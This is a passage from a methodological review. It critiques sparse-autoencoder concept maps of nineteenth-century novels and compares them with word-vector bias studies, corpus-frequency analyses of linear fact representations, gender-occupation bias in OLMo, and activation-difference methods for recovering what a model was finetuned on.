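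They argue that the map reflects the books. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character defends accepting a proposal for financial security, and in *Jane Eyre*, an inheritance allows the heroine to marry as an equal. They say the weak link with love fits a period when people considered marriage a rational arrangement and love an unstable basis for it.

These examples are real, but examples of the opposite result would have been just as easy to find. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Charlotte Lucas accepts a man whom Elizabeth Bennet has just refused, and Elizabeth later marries for love. In *Middlemarch*, Dorothea Brooke gives up her first husband's fortune to marry the man she loves. If the map had shown a strong link between marriage and love, these scenes would have seemed to confirm it. The comparison with the novels would be much more convincing if the researchers had written down beforehand which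 links they expected and which they did not.

Mahran and Simbeck's abstract lists class among the corpus's central themes, along with gender, marriage and morality, but class barely appears in the map. They suggest that society, class and scandal are difficult to capture in short prompts, partly because the concepts are broadly defined and annotators disagree about them. This may be true of class and scandal, but society has one of the highest average APs of any concept, so the explanation is incomplete.

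### What an average precision of 0.25 means

The average AP in each layer is between 0.22 and 0.27. How good this is depends on how common the concepts are in the probing set, because a feature that ranks prompts at random gets an AP close to the share of prompts that have the concept. An AP of 0.25 is therefore well above chance for a concept that appears in 5% of prompts, but about chance for one that appears in 25%.

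The *GPT & Prejudice* model card doesn't list these shares. The average share would be 9% if every prompt had exactly one of the eleven labels, 18% with two labels per prompt, and 27% with three. A sentence about a father who arranges his daughter's marriage could qualify for male, female, family and marriage at once, so these concepts might have especially large shares. The best detector's AP of 0.74, for male, is impressive if a fifth of the prompts concern men, but less so if half of them do. The feature may also respond mainly to words like "he" and "Mr", which a model could learn from almost any English text.

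Choosing each feature's primary concept by raw AP also favours concepts with many prompts. In the worked example, 40% of the prompts were about marriage and 20% about wealth. The feature's AP was about twice the chance level for marriage and three times the chance level for wealth, but marriage became the primary concept because its raw AP was higher. Differences in prompt numbers may therefore partly explain why female has the most features and wealth so few.

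The selection steps also make chance results look better. A feature unrelated to a given concept still has roughly even odds of a positive ΔP for it. With eleven concepts to try, almost every such feature would have a positive ΔP for at least one, and the procedure would then give it the label with the highest AP. One could measure this effect without any new training by shuffling the labels among the prompts, repeating every step and examining the resulting APs.

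However, a low AP doesn't always mean that a feature is a poor detector. Suppose that 133 of the 665 prompts, or 20%, are about marriage, and that a feature responds only to proposals. It fires on ten prompts, all of them about marriage. Since it misses the other 123, its AP is

(10/133) × 1 + (123/133) × 0.2 ≈ 0.26

This feature never fires on prompts without marriage, yet its score is within the published range. Autoencoders often produce narrow features like this one, so some of the features behind the averages may be much better than their scores suggest. The two firing rates would identify such features, because the rate on prompts without marriage is zero here, whereas ΔP is only 0.075. Reporting both rates would show whether a feature is narrow and reliable or broad and noisy.

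The same effect complicates the findings about polarity. Mahran and Simbeck observe that average polarity drops from 0.41 in layer 2 to about 0.22 or 0.23 in the last two layers, and conclude that later features combine more concepts. If wealth also appeared in 133 prompts, including five of the ten that activate our proposal feature, the feature's AP for wealth would be about 0.21 and its polarity about 0.19, below the average for the last layer. The feature would look entangled even though it responds only to proposals. When a feature fires rarely, its AP for every concept stays close to that concept's share of the prompts, so its two highest scores tend to be close together. Polarity could therefore fall with depth because later features are narrower, even if they don't combine more concepts.

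The early peak is also uncertain because layer 2 has only nine selective features. One of them, a male detector with an AP of 0.56, has a polarity of 1.00 because it has no secondary concept. Without it, the layer's average polarity would be about 0.33.

### Where the links come from

The links between concepts are the most interesting part of the paper because they seem to show how the novels connect different subjects, but the probing set alone can also produce links.

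Suppose there are 100 prompts, of which 20 are about marriage, 20 about wealth and 20 about love. Ten of the marriage prompts also mention wealth, and two also mention love. A feature fires equally strongly on all 20 marriage prompts and on nothing else, so it is a perfect marriage detector and is indifferent to both wealth and love. For the two other concepts, we get

ΔP for wealth = 10/20 − 10/80 = 0.375

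ΔP for love = 2/20 − 18/80 = −0.125

The procedure discards love and keeps wealth, which has an AP of 0.35 against a chance level of 0.20. If that is strong enough for wealth to count as a secondary concept, the feature will appear on the map as a link between marriage and wealth. The link comes entirely from the choice of sentences in the probing set, so it would appear even if the training corpus had never mentioned the two together.

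An analyst can check for this by comparing marriage prompts that mention wealth with marriage prompts that don't. Our invented feature responds equally to both, so it shows no association. If a feature responded more strongly to the prompts that mention wealth, the association would at least reflect something about the feature, although the word "money" in the prompt could still be the cause.

The maps also favour concepts that have many features. The width of a link depends on how many features two concepts share. It is normalized for each layer but, unlike PMI, does not correct for how often each concept appears. Female, with 121 features, has more chances to be linked to other concepts than love does, and the weak link between love and marriage may only mean that there are few love features. Wealth is an exception, because it is rarely a primary concept but is the fourth most common secondary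 one. This could mean that money is tied to other subjects in the novels, but we would also expect it if most wealth prompts were also about marriage or family.

Mahran and Simbeck describe male as having the purest detectors and female as a hub that rarely appears alone. Six of the seven strongest detectors they list are for male, which supports this contrast. But the two concepts differ little across all their features. About 8% of the features for each have no secondary concept (six of 74 for male and ten of 121 for female), and the average polarity is 0.30 for male and 0.27 for female. Mahran and Simbeck speculate that the contrast may come from women writers who describe men from the outside.

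The first version of the paper complicates this explanation. In the last layer of the model trained on Austen alone, the most connected concept was male, not female. Austen was also a woman writing mostly from women's points of view, so the authors' sex can't explain why the hub changed. The change might be due to the wider range of novels, the new probing set, the different number of layers or chance variation in training. All of these differed between the two versions, so we can't tell which was responsible by comparing them.

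The core of gender, family and marriage appears at every depth, but this is weaker evidence than independent findings would be, because each layer only updates the vector from the layer before. Neighbouring layers therefore contain much of the same information. Feature 2130 in the list of top detectors is a likely example, since it is a male detector in both layer 3 (with an AP of 0.59) and layer 4 (0.61). Separate autoencoders have no particular reason to use the same number for the same pattern, unless they started from the same random weights and then learned from very similar hidden states. The 523 selective features may therefore represent far fewer than 523 different patterns.

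The evidence from layer 1 is particularly weak. The paper reports a cosine similarity above 0.80 throughout between hidden states and their reconstructions, but its table gives 0.705 for layer 1. At 0.705, a reconstruction can account for only about half of a hidden state's squared length (0.705² ≈ 0.50), compared with 64% at 0.80. The claim that "female" anchors the model's earliest structure depends on four features from the layer 1 autoencoder.

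### What a control model would add

Neither version reports a control model, whether untrained or trained on other books. The main result may therefore not be specific to the training books, because most English text connects women, men, families and marriage, and so do the prompts. Even an untrained model may have features that respond consistently to the prompts. It seems reasonable to apply the standard used in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), which looks for traces of nationality in the hidden states of a model that writes academic text. That paper follows Belinkov in asking for baselines and control tasks before treating a successful probe as evidence of real encoding.

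Meeting this requirement would take little compute. According to the *GPT & Prejudice* card, no training run took more than two hours on a cluster with eight processors per node. A research group that can train one such model can probably train several, and including an untrained model would add no training time.

One good control would be to train a model on novels by men from the same period. If "female" were the hub there too, the explanation about women's points of view would look doubtful. A second, rougher control could leave out the passages in which marriage and money appear together. Repeating the original training with different random seeds would show how many of the links reappear. The probing set should stay the same throughout, or we would have the same problem as with the two published versions.

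Until someone runs such controls, the link between marriage and wealth could come from the novels, the probing set or English prose in general.

### Choosing the concepts beforehand

Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that their results depend on the eleven concepts, and that religion, education or politics might have led to different insights. They see this as a strength because analysts can design a probing set to suit their question. A company could choose gender, occupation, promotion and salary to look for bias in hiring, while a hospital might choose gender, diagnosis, treatment and insurance coverage.

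This is a good reply when the analyst already has a specific question. Someone worried that a model associates men with promotion doesn't need a method that discovers religion as a theme. Deciding what to test before seeing the results is even an advantage over searching freely through thousands of features. But the reply works less well for the larger aim of studying a corpus that nobody can read, because the analyst may not know what to put on the list.

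A missing concept can also distort the links between the concepts that are present. The map for layer 8, for instance, links duty and marriage. The link could reflect a view in the novels that marrying is a duty, or it could come from a feature for religion that fires on prompts about church weddings and on prompts about moral obligations. We can't tell which without adding religion to the probing set or reading the prompts that activate the feature.

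The procedure also gives every selective feature a primary concept from the list, so it can't show that the list was inadequate. A count of the features that responded strongly to the prompts but fitted none of the eleven concepts well would be useful. An analyst could read the novel passages that activate those features most strongly and add new concepts where necessary. This would bring back some of the problems with labels based on top examples, but it would reveal subjects that nobody had thought of.

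Other studies don't require a list of hypotheses in advance. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) takes its candidate labels from text that the model generated, then uses them to search an autoencoder with 82,944 features for recurring writing behaviours. But generated text is a limited guide to a corpus, because the model may rarely write about some of the subjects it learned, and its output depends on the prompts.

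*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, whose intended uses include digital humanities, also starts without a list of categories. It warns that a strong activation does not always mean a theme is important, and that biases in the descriptions used to name features can carry over into the themes. It therefore recommends checking the results by hand before drawing conclusions about sensitive subjects. Analysts still influence the results when they choose categories after the analysis, because an open search leaves them more to interpret.

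*Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* applies the idea to music by training autoencoders on the hidden states of models that generate it. It argues that features matching familiar ideas, such as chord progressions, show how these ideas can emerge from statistical patterns, while features that match nothing familiar may point to patterns that existing theories have overlooked. A fixed probing set based on standard music theory would be unlikely to find the unfamiliar features. However, it is hard to tell whether an unfamiliar feature is a discovery about music or an artefact of the autoencoder, because there is no established category to compare it with.

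### Historical studies that use a ready-made model

*Disentangling language change* (Matthews, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2025) looks very similar to *GPT and Prejudice* but studies something different, because its model did not learn from the books being studied. The researchers traced the French word "indigène" ("indigenous" or "native") through books published between 1825 and 1950. They expected the word to refer more often to plants and animals in the early nineteenth century, and more often to people in an ethnic, legal or military sense later, as France extended its colonial laws.

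They collected 210,305 sentences containing the word "indigène" from about 71,000 French National Library volumes. They fed these sentences to CamemBERT, an existing French language model, and took the final hidden state at "indigène" in each. They trained their autoencoders only on these hidden states, so every feature had to concern some difference in how writers used the word. GPT-4o then labeled each feature using five sentences that activated it strongly and five that did not activate it.

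The features changed over time as expected, and periods further apart differed more in their patterns of active features. The average hidden state hardly changed across periods, which suggests that the autoencoder found differences that averaging obscured.

Matthews and colleagues tested the labels by having a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, predict from each label which sentences would activate the feature. They used sentences with any level of activation, not just the strongest, which avoided a common weakness of automatic labels. In their best autoencoder, 281 of 4,096 features (about 7%) passed a strict threshold. But the test used only six sentences per feature, three that activated it and three that did not. Flipping a coin for each sentence would get all six right for about 64 of the 4,096 features, so some of the 281 probably passed by luck.

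In some ways, this is stronger evidence about the French sentences than the map is about the English novels. The researchers had a hypothesis about the outcome, but they didn't choose the themes in advance, and they can go back and read the sentences. However, CamemBERT only processed these sentences and wasn't trained on them, so the study can't show what a model learns from a historical corpus. To study that with this material, one could train a separate model on the books from each period and give every model the same sentences about "indigène". The imbalance in the collection would make this difficult, because it has 92,767 sentences from 1901 to 1925 but only 4,942 from 1851 to 1875. A model trained on less text might seem different just because it had learned less.

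Historians can also study a model through its outputs. A Programming Historian tutorial shows how to apply GPT-2 to a large collection of texts and look for broad themes in its responses to prompts. This is easier than analysing hidden states, and the results can be read directly. However, GPT-2 had already been trained on a great deal of web text, so a theme in its responses may not come from the historian's collection. Training a model from scratch avoids this problem, whether one studies its outputs or its hidden states, but requires enough text. The model of the novels still had a fairly high perplexity after training on 7.6 million tokens.

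Apart from a control model, *GPT and Prejudice* most needs an outside measure to test its map against. *ChronoLens*, a project on language change, compared its sparse representations with linguistic statistics and found a correlation of 0.72. The correlation was only 0.29 for ordinary hidden-state vectors and 0.28 for a single autoencoder for all the data. A similar comparison would be possible for *GPT and Prejudice*, since all 37 novels are in the public domain. One could, for example, rank the 55 pairs of concepts by how closely the novels connect them and see whether the map puts them in a similar order.

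## Checks against word counts and outside records

Several studies have compared what researchers found inside a model with a survey, a census or word counts from the corpus. Most of the early work used word vectors, which are simpler than hidden states because each word has the same vector in every sentence. The analyst feeds no text into the model, so a theme cannot come from input text. If the vectors link marriage with wealth, the link must come from the training corpus, chance variation in training, or the way the analyst measured it.

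### Comparing word vectors with people's associations

Psychologists measure unconscious associations with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into categories. Someone who associates men with science will usually sort faster when "male" and "science" share a key than when "female" and "science" do. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced a counterpart for word vectors. To test for a link between men and science, it first gives each science or arts word c a score:

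g(c) = average cosine similarity to male words − average cosine similarity to female words

The effect size is the average score of the science words minus the average score of the arts words, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. Suppose "math" scores 0.10, "algebra" 0.06, "poetry" −0.08 and "literature" −0.04. The averages are 0.08 and −0.06, the standard deviation is about 0.084, and the effect size is 0.14/0.084, or about 1.7. If every score were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.7. A large effect size therefore means that the two groups of words are clearly separated, but not that the association is strong or appears often in the corpus.

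Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to vectors trained on web text and reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had found in people. According to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019), the training corpus contained 840 billion words, and the researchers also compared the vectors for occupations with US labour statistics. The results show that web text contains associations many people share and that word vectors preserve them. These results are weaker evidence about any particular corpus, because a widely shared association will appear in almost any large collection of English.

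Choosing the word lists also has the same drawback as choosing the eleven concepts for the novels. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of caste, which an expert from the United States might not think to look for. Its method searches the vectors for biases without a prepared list of categories, and crowd workers found the results largely consistent with human stereotypes. Researchers still use fixed lists. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text in Indian languages, used sets of about 18 to 20 Hindi words to test a million samples of each style of text for biases about caste, gender, race, region and religion.

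### A century of occupations

In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues compared word vectors with US census data. They used vectors that other researchers had trained separately on American English from each decade between 1910 and 1990, as well as vectors trained on recent Google News articles. They calculated whether each occupation's vector was closer to the average vector of words for women or of words for men.

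In the Google News vectors, the proportion of women in an occupation in 2015 (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 46% of the variation in these scores. The relationship was also statistically significant in every decade from 1910 to 1990, and its form hardly changed. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce of about 12% women, whichever decade the vectors came from.

The vectors for different decades are controls for one another, so a consistent difference between them probably comes from the text. Garg and colleagues also found that the average score moved towards women between the 1950s and the 1990s, as more women entered these occupations. This trend is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each decade, because any two things that rise steadily over forty years will correlate.

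However, the census describes the workforce, not the corpus. Garg and colleagues didn't count how often the texts mentioned women in each occupation, but they found signs that the texts differed from the workforce. Crowd workers had rated how strongly people associate each occupation with women or men. These ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the vectors' scores, compared with 41% for employment in the same occupations. When a single regression included both, only the ratings remained significant. The vectors therefore followed stereotypes more closely than employment, and an analyst who treated them as a record of who did which job would make systematic errors.

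Ambiguous words can make the ethnic comparisons misleading. Garg and colleagues represented ethnic groups by their typical last names, and the occupation most closely associated with white Americans was "smith". Smith is also a common white American surname, so they excluded it from their regressions. They also removed "conductor", because it can refer to trains or music.

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, asked people about their associations directly. They surveyed 398 people in the United States about 59 words for things such as foods, sports, occupations and types of music. One question asked people to rate a steak from 0 (very feminine) to 100 (very masculine), and others asked about race and class. To find the corresponding direction in the vectors, the researchers subtracted "woman" from "man", "she" from "he" and so on, then averaged the differences.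 A word's position along this direction gave its gender score. Here are the correlations with the survey for gender and race:

| Training corpus | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Web pages | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Google Books, 2000–2012 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

The correlations for class were between 0.40 and 0.60. All four sets of vectors recovered the gender associations well, but the results for race varied greatly. The Google Books vectors may have done badly on race because technical and scientific books contain few racial associations. But Kozlowski and colleagues had converted that corpus to lowercase, which left four pairs of words to define race instead of six, and the training programs differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the books.

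They suggest that the results on class may be weaker because people disagree more about class, because writers disagree with the people in the survey, or because "rich" and "poor" don't capture class as well as "man" and "woman" capture gender. The last explanation may also apply to class in the map of the novels.

Black artists in Detroit helped to create techno music in the 1980s, but both the survey respondents and the Google News vectors placed it towards the white end of the scale. The vectors matched a current association that is historically misleading. Agreement with a survey is therefore evidence that vectors capture shared associations, but it doesn't make them a reliable source on the facts behind those associations.

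A theme can also be easy to measure while accounting for little of the variance among word vectors. Across all the Google News vectors, the gender direction accounted for 0.57% of the variance and the class direction for 0.47%. An average direction accounts for about 0.33%, because each vector has 300 numbers. An analyst who looked only at the directions with the most variance could easily miss gender, even though its correlation with the survey was 0.88.

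### Which documents create an association

A census or a survey can't identify the text that produced an association. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, approached this by asking how the association would change without a given document. If B(w) is the effect size in the original vectors and B(w̃) is the effect size in vectors trained without the document, the document's contribution is

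ΔB = B(w) − B(w̃)

GloVe is a program that learns vectors from a table of co-occurrence counts. Retraining it once for every document would take far too long, so the researchers developed an approximation. Their method subtracts one document's counts from the table, estimates how the vectors of the test words would change, and recalculates the effect size. It saves time by treating the words' neighbour vectors as fixed.

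Brunet and colleagues applied the method to a small version of Wikipedia and to twenty years of *New York Times* articles. They checked the estimates by removing sets of documents and retraining the vectors several times with different random seeds. They couldn't check single documents, because the chance variation between training runs was larger than the effect of a typical document. The estimates for sets agreed closely with the retraining results (r² of at least 0.985). Only two of the 36 sets chosen at random had a significant effect, compared with 38 of the 40 sets chosen by the method.

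Most of the influential *New York Times* articles affected the link between men and science in the direction one would expect. Those that strengthened it included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men. Those that weakened it included interviews with female scientists and an article about the obstacles women face in astronomy. But a guide to events on Long Island strengthened the link even though it advertised an astronomy event run by a group for women in science.

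Some influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms. The same kind of indirect effect kept the months in a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed the months' direct co-occurrences. This indirect effect also explains why simple counting missed important documents. On the Wikipedia corpus, Brunet and colleagues used a version of the PMI table to choose the ten documents that contributed most to the bias. Removing those documents reduced the effect size by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten their own method chose.

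Counts may still be better for detecting a direct change in the text. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) describes an experiment that added text to a corpus in two steps to reduce gender bias. A measure based on direct co-occurrence changed by an average of 0.044 and then 0.016, while one based on vector similarity changed by 0.037 and then 0.012. The vector measure changed slightly less at each step, as we would expect if indirect associations help preserve the original pattern in the vectors.

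Removing 0.07% of the *New York Times* articles reversed the association between men and science. The fragility of the test explains this better than the idea that a few articles were responsible for most of the newspaper's bias. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their respective lists. A rare word's vector depends on a few passages, but the test gives it as much weight as a common word's. Removing a handful of articles can therefore change the result without changing how the newspaper generally writes about men and science.

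Removing chosen documents and retraining comes closer to the ideal control model than anything else in the word-vector studies. It also identifies which documents contain an association better than the probes for seen and unseen text did. But the method requires word counts for every document, so it cannot be used when the corpus is unavailable.

### Facts as linear transformations

Hidden states are harder to check against the training corpus because they also depend on the input text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) simplified the task in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* by studying facts, such as which instrument a musician plays. They counted how often the two parts of each fact appeared together in the corpus.

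When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", it computes a hidden state for the subject, "Miles Davis", in a middle layer. Call this s. Later layers eventually produce the final hidden state o, from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet". The calculation from s to o passes through many layers and is far from linear. A linear relational embedding approximates it with one matrix W and one vector b:

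o ≈ Ws + b

This is like replacing a curve with its tangent. At x = 3, the curve y = x² has a value of 9 and a slope of 6, so the tangent gives 9.6 at x = 3.1, close to the true value of 9.61. For a hidden state, the matrix W takes the place of the slope. Merullo and colleagues calculated W and b from eight examples of a relation, averaged the results, and adjusted the size of W for each relation. They then tested whether the same W and b worked for other musicians, such as Cat Stevens and his guitar.

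Merullo and colleagues measured the quality of the linear approximation in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the approximation leads to the same next token as the full model. Causality is how often an edit based on the approximation changes the model's answer as intended. For example, an analyst might edit the hidden state for "Miles Davis" so that the model predicts "guitar". They generally preferred causality because a model early in training may predict the same token for almost every prompt. An approximation that always gives that token would score high on faithfulness without capturing the relation.

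The researchers started with 25 relations, including countries and their capitals, companies and their chief executives, and people and their mothers. They dropped the one that matched landmarks with continents because the answer was Antarctica in 74% of cases. They studied two sizes of OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI released with its training corpus, Dolma, and GPT-J, an older open model trained on the Pile.

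For OLMo, the researchers counted how often a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, and repeated the analysis on eight copies of the model saved at different points in training. Counting by sequence matters because a long document may be split into several sequences, and the model never processes words from different sequences together. For GPT-J, they had to count whole documents with a search index. On OLMo, the two ways of counting gave very similar results.

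Causality was higher for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together more often, with a correlation of 0.82. It correlated less strongly with how often the subjects appeared (0.66) and how often the objects appeared (0.59). So how often "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" appear together seems to matter more than how often either one appears.

### The thresholds and what they mean

Merullo and colleagues treated a causality score above 0.9 as nearly perfect. Relations reached this level on average once their subjects and objects had appeared together about

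- 1,000 times for OLMo-7B,
- 2,000 times for GPT-J, and
- 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

The names give the approximate number of weights in billions, and GPT-J has about six billion. This suggests that larger models need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this, especially since their training corpora differed.

The thresholds are for the average number of co-occurrences in a relation, so they don't mean that a model learns a particular fact on its thousandth appearance. Some relations below the threshold also had good linear approximations. For relations above it, the stage of training made little difference. Even the copy of OLMo that had processed only 41 billion of about two trillion tokens usually had good approximations for relations that had already passed the threshold.

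That result makes it less likely that causality and counts rise together simply because both increase during training. But it doesn't prove that frequency causes the linear structure, because common relations may also be simpler. Countries and capitals, for example, appear in lists and tables with a regular format, which might help a model learn a linear rule. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on corpora that differ only in how often certain pairs appear.

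The corpus can also contain information for which the linear method finds no good approximation. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars after seeing a few examples, but causality for this relation was only 44%. The stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average. An analyst who relied on the linear method would underestimate what the model had learned from rare text.

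It would be useful to know whether similar thresholds apply to the association between marriage and wealth in the novels. The novels contain 7.6 million tokens, or about 30,000 sequences of 256 tokens. A pair of words would have to appear together in roughly one in seven sequences to reach 4,000 co-occurrences in a single pass. The model trained on the novels is also much smaller than OLMo-1B. Few associations in the novels might therefore leave a clear linear trace, but the comparison is uncertain because training may repeat the same text, and an association between themes, unlike a fact, has no single answer.

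### Estimating corpus frequencies from a model

If linear structure follows frequency, an analyst might be able to estimate how often a term appeared in a corpus that is not public. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on one model, for which they knew the true counts, and used it to predict the counts for relations the forest had not seen.

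The random forest used faithfulness, causality and related scores as inputs. A second forest, trained for comparison, used the probability that the language model gave to the correct answer and how often it answered correctly. If internal structure added nothing to the information in the outputs, the two forests should have performed equally well.

A prediction counted as accurate if it was within a factor of ten of the truth. For a name that appeared 27,000 times, any prediction from 2,700 to 270,000 would pass. In training and testing on OLMo, predictions from the internal measures fell within this range for about 70% of the object counts, roughly 30 percentage points more than predictions from the outputs alone. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about eight, compared with 67 for the outputs.

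The more important test is whether a random forest trained on one language model works on another, because an analyst of a closed corpus has no true counts to train on. These are the percentages of predictions within a factor of ten:

| Information used | Objects in GPT-J's corpus | Objects in OLMo's corpus | Pairs in GPT-J's corpus | Pairs in OLMo's corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal measures | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
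| Output probabilities and accuracy | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Average count only | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

Each figure has an uncertainty of 7 to 17 percentage points. The internal measures clearly improved predictions of object counts for GPT-J, but in the opposite direction the advantage was small and could be due to chance. Merullo and colleagues describe the improvement over the baseline for pairs as slight. Counts for different pairs tend to be similar, so guessing the average already does well.

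The poor results for pairs are disappointing for the study of themes. An object count estimates how often "trumpet" appears in the corpus, while a pair count estimates how often the word appears with "Miles Davis". Someone studying the association between marriage and wealth would need a pair count.

The random forest's predictions for GPT-J vary widely in accuracy. It predicted about 3.0 million appearances for Australia, and the true number was about 3.6 million. For the constellation Boötes, it predicted 974,550, but the true number was 2,817. Princess Diana is in the test twice, as the mother of Prince William and of Prince Harry. Her name appears 27,094 times in the corpus, but the random forest predicted 5,826 with William as the subject and 131 with Harry.

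Both estimates were for the same name in the same corpus, so they differed by a factor of 44 only because the analyst used a different prince. This is another case where the input text affects a result that is supposed to describe the training corpus. Averaging over many subjects might help, but some names may belong to only one relation in the test.

Using the method on a closed corpus also presents practical obstacles. The analyst needs the model's weights and, to scale predictions as Merullo and colleagues did, the total number of tokens the model was trained on. A developer who keeps the corpus secret may not publish that number either.

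Most importantly, the study covers facts and not social themes. A model may associate pilots with men, but that isn't a fixed relation like the one between France and its capital, Paris. Merullo and colleagues left such associations for later work because they are harder to count. It isn't obvious what to count for a theme such as marriage and wealth, since writers can connect the two without using either word.

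### Whether a model keeps the proportions of its corpus

If language models reproduced the proportions in their training text, an analyst who found a social association in a model could easily tell how strong it was in the corpus. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether OLMo-7B reproduces these proportions for gender and occupation. The study examined the model's writing rather than its hidden states, but it could compare that writing with the actual training corpus.

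Researchers took up to 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted words for women and men in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations were associated more with women than with men. Women were also less common in these sentences than in the workforce, so the data differed from the workforce before any model was trained on it.

Next, they had three versions of the model complete sentences or write descriptions about each occupation. The base version had learned only from Dolma. A second version had further training on examples of instructions and good answers (supervised finetuning, or SFT), and the third, called Instruct, had also been trained to prefer some answers to others. They produced more than three million responses, discarded those with no gendered words or with words for both genders, and calculated the percentage of the rest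 that were about women. The average differences from the corpus were:

| Version | Change in women's share |
|---|---|
| Base | −8.5 percentage points |
| SFT | +10.5 percentage points |
| Instruct | +27.1 percentage points |

Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplifies the bias in its corpus. Their phrase "de-amplifies women" describes the same result, since women were already underrepresented. If women made up 30% of the mentions of an occupation in Dolma, the average change would reduce their share to about 21%.

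The base model seems to have shifted most occupations towards men. "Amplifies" could also mean that the model exaggerates whatever pattern the corpus has, making nurses more female and builders more male, but the results don't fit that meaning well. Dolma associates personal care and service occupations more with women, but the base model reduced women's share there by 5.6 points. Cleaning was the only sector in which women's share increased.

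Part of the shift may come from how the researchers counted. In the corpus, they counted gendered words, but in the model's writing they counted whole responses and discarded those with both male and female words. If 70% of the model's gendered words about lawyers were male and each response contained two, chosen independently, 49% of responses would have only male words and 9% only female words. After the mixed responses were discarded, women's share would be 9 out of 58, or about 16%, even though 30% of the gendered words were female. This method would exaggerate the majority gender's share in every occupation, so it can't explain the results for personal care, but it could account for some of the average change.

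The versions also received different prompts, which complicates the comparison. The base model received unfinished sentences such as "The [occupation] works", while the other two received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]." Thaler and colleagues needed different prompts because the base model doesn't answer requests coherently. But even without finetuning, a request for a specific person may lead a model to write about women more often than an unfinished sentence does. Giving all three versions the unfinished sentences would separate the effect of the prompt from that of finetuning, at least roughly.

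The finetuning data probably also contributed. In the SFT examples, 39% of the gendered words were female, which Thaler and colleagues describe as more balanced than Dolma. In Instruct's preference data, the accepted answers were more balanced than the rejected ones. Neither dataset had a majority of female words, yet Instruct's responses overrepresented women in most occupations. The proportions in a model's writing may therefore differ from those in every dataset used to train it.

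A summary score can hide this. Thaler and colleagues also measured how far each occupation was from an even split between women and men, on a scale where a split of 75 to 25 scores 0.25. The average was 0.25 for both the Dolma corpus and Instruct, even though the imbalance favoured men in Dolma and mostly favoured women in Instruct.

Finetuning changed the occupations' relative positions less than it changed the percentages. The base model's results correlated strongly with the corpus, while the correlations for the two finetuned versions were moderate to low. Instruct increased women's share by 52 points in the life and social sciences but by only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair. An analyst with access only to Instruct could still tell that these manual jobs were associated with men, but would badly overestimate how often the corpus mentioned women in most occupations.

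## Experiments that hide known training data from the analyst

Thaler and colleagues could check OLMo against its corpus, but they did not choose what the corpus contained. In a finetuning experiment, the experimenter chooses a subject, finetunes a model on text about it, and gives an analyst the model without the text. The experimenter can then check the analyst's guess about the subject. The model before finetuning also serves as a close control.

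Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 33 finetuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, uses ordinary web text unrelated to the hidden subject, so the subject can't come from the input text.

### How the lens works

Minder and colleagues run both models on the same 10,000 samples of web text. At the middle layer, they subtract one hidden state from the other for each of the first five tokens:

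δⱼ = hⱼ(finetuned) − hⱼ(original)

where j is the token's position. They then average over the 10,000 samples, which leaves five vectors, one for each position.

Suppose one direction in the hidden states represents cooking. Here are some invented readings along it, all at the second token of a web page:

| Web page | Original model | Finetuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football report | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
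| Soup recipe | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Privacy notice | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The recipe has the highest reading in both models, but the subtraction removes most of that reading. The average difference of 0.9 shows that finetuning shifted the hidden states towards cooking, even on a page about football.

The researchers turn a vector into words with a Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a second prompt. This prompt contains repeated words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark, where the vector is inserted. If the model continues the pattern, it repeats whatever the vector represents. Words from the prompt can also appear in the output, so the researchers use three prompts with different words and keep only the tokens that rank highly in all of them. They also try 30 strengths for the inserted vector and have a language model choose the one that gives the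 largest set of related words.

That last step, a search for coherent words, is likely to turn up something coherent whether or not training put it there. As a check, Minder and colleagues measured how many relevant words they got from each model's average hidden states, without subtracting. The differences gave many more, so the search alone can't explain the results.

The other way to interpret a vector is steering, in which the researchers multiply the vector by a factor and add the result to the hidden state at every token while the finetuned model generates text. They use the largest factor that still produces coherent text, then look at what the text is about.

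Finally, a language model (GPT-5) acts as the analyst. It receives the top 20 words for each position from both the Patchscope and the logit lens, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 everyday requests. It may also send a limited number of prompts to the two models. The analyst then describes what the finetuning was for, and another language model, which is given the correct answer, scores the description from 1 to 5.

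### A model trained on bad baking advice

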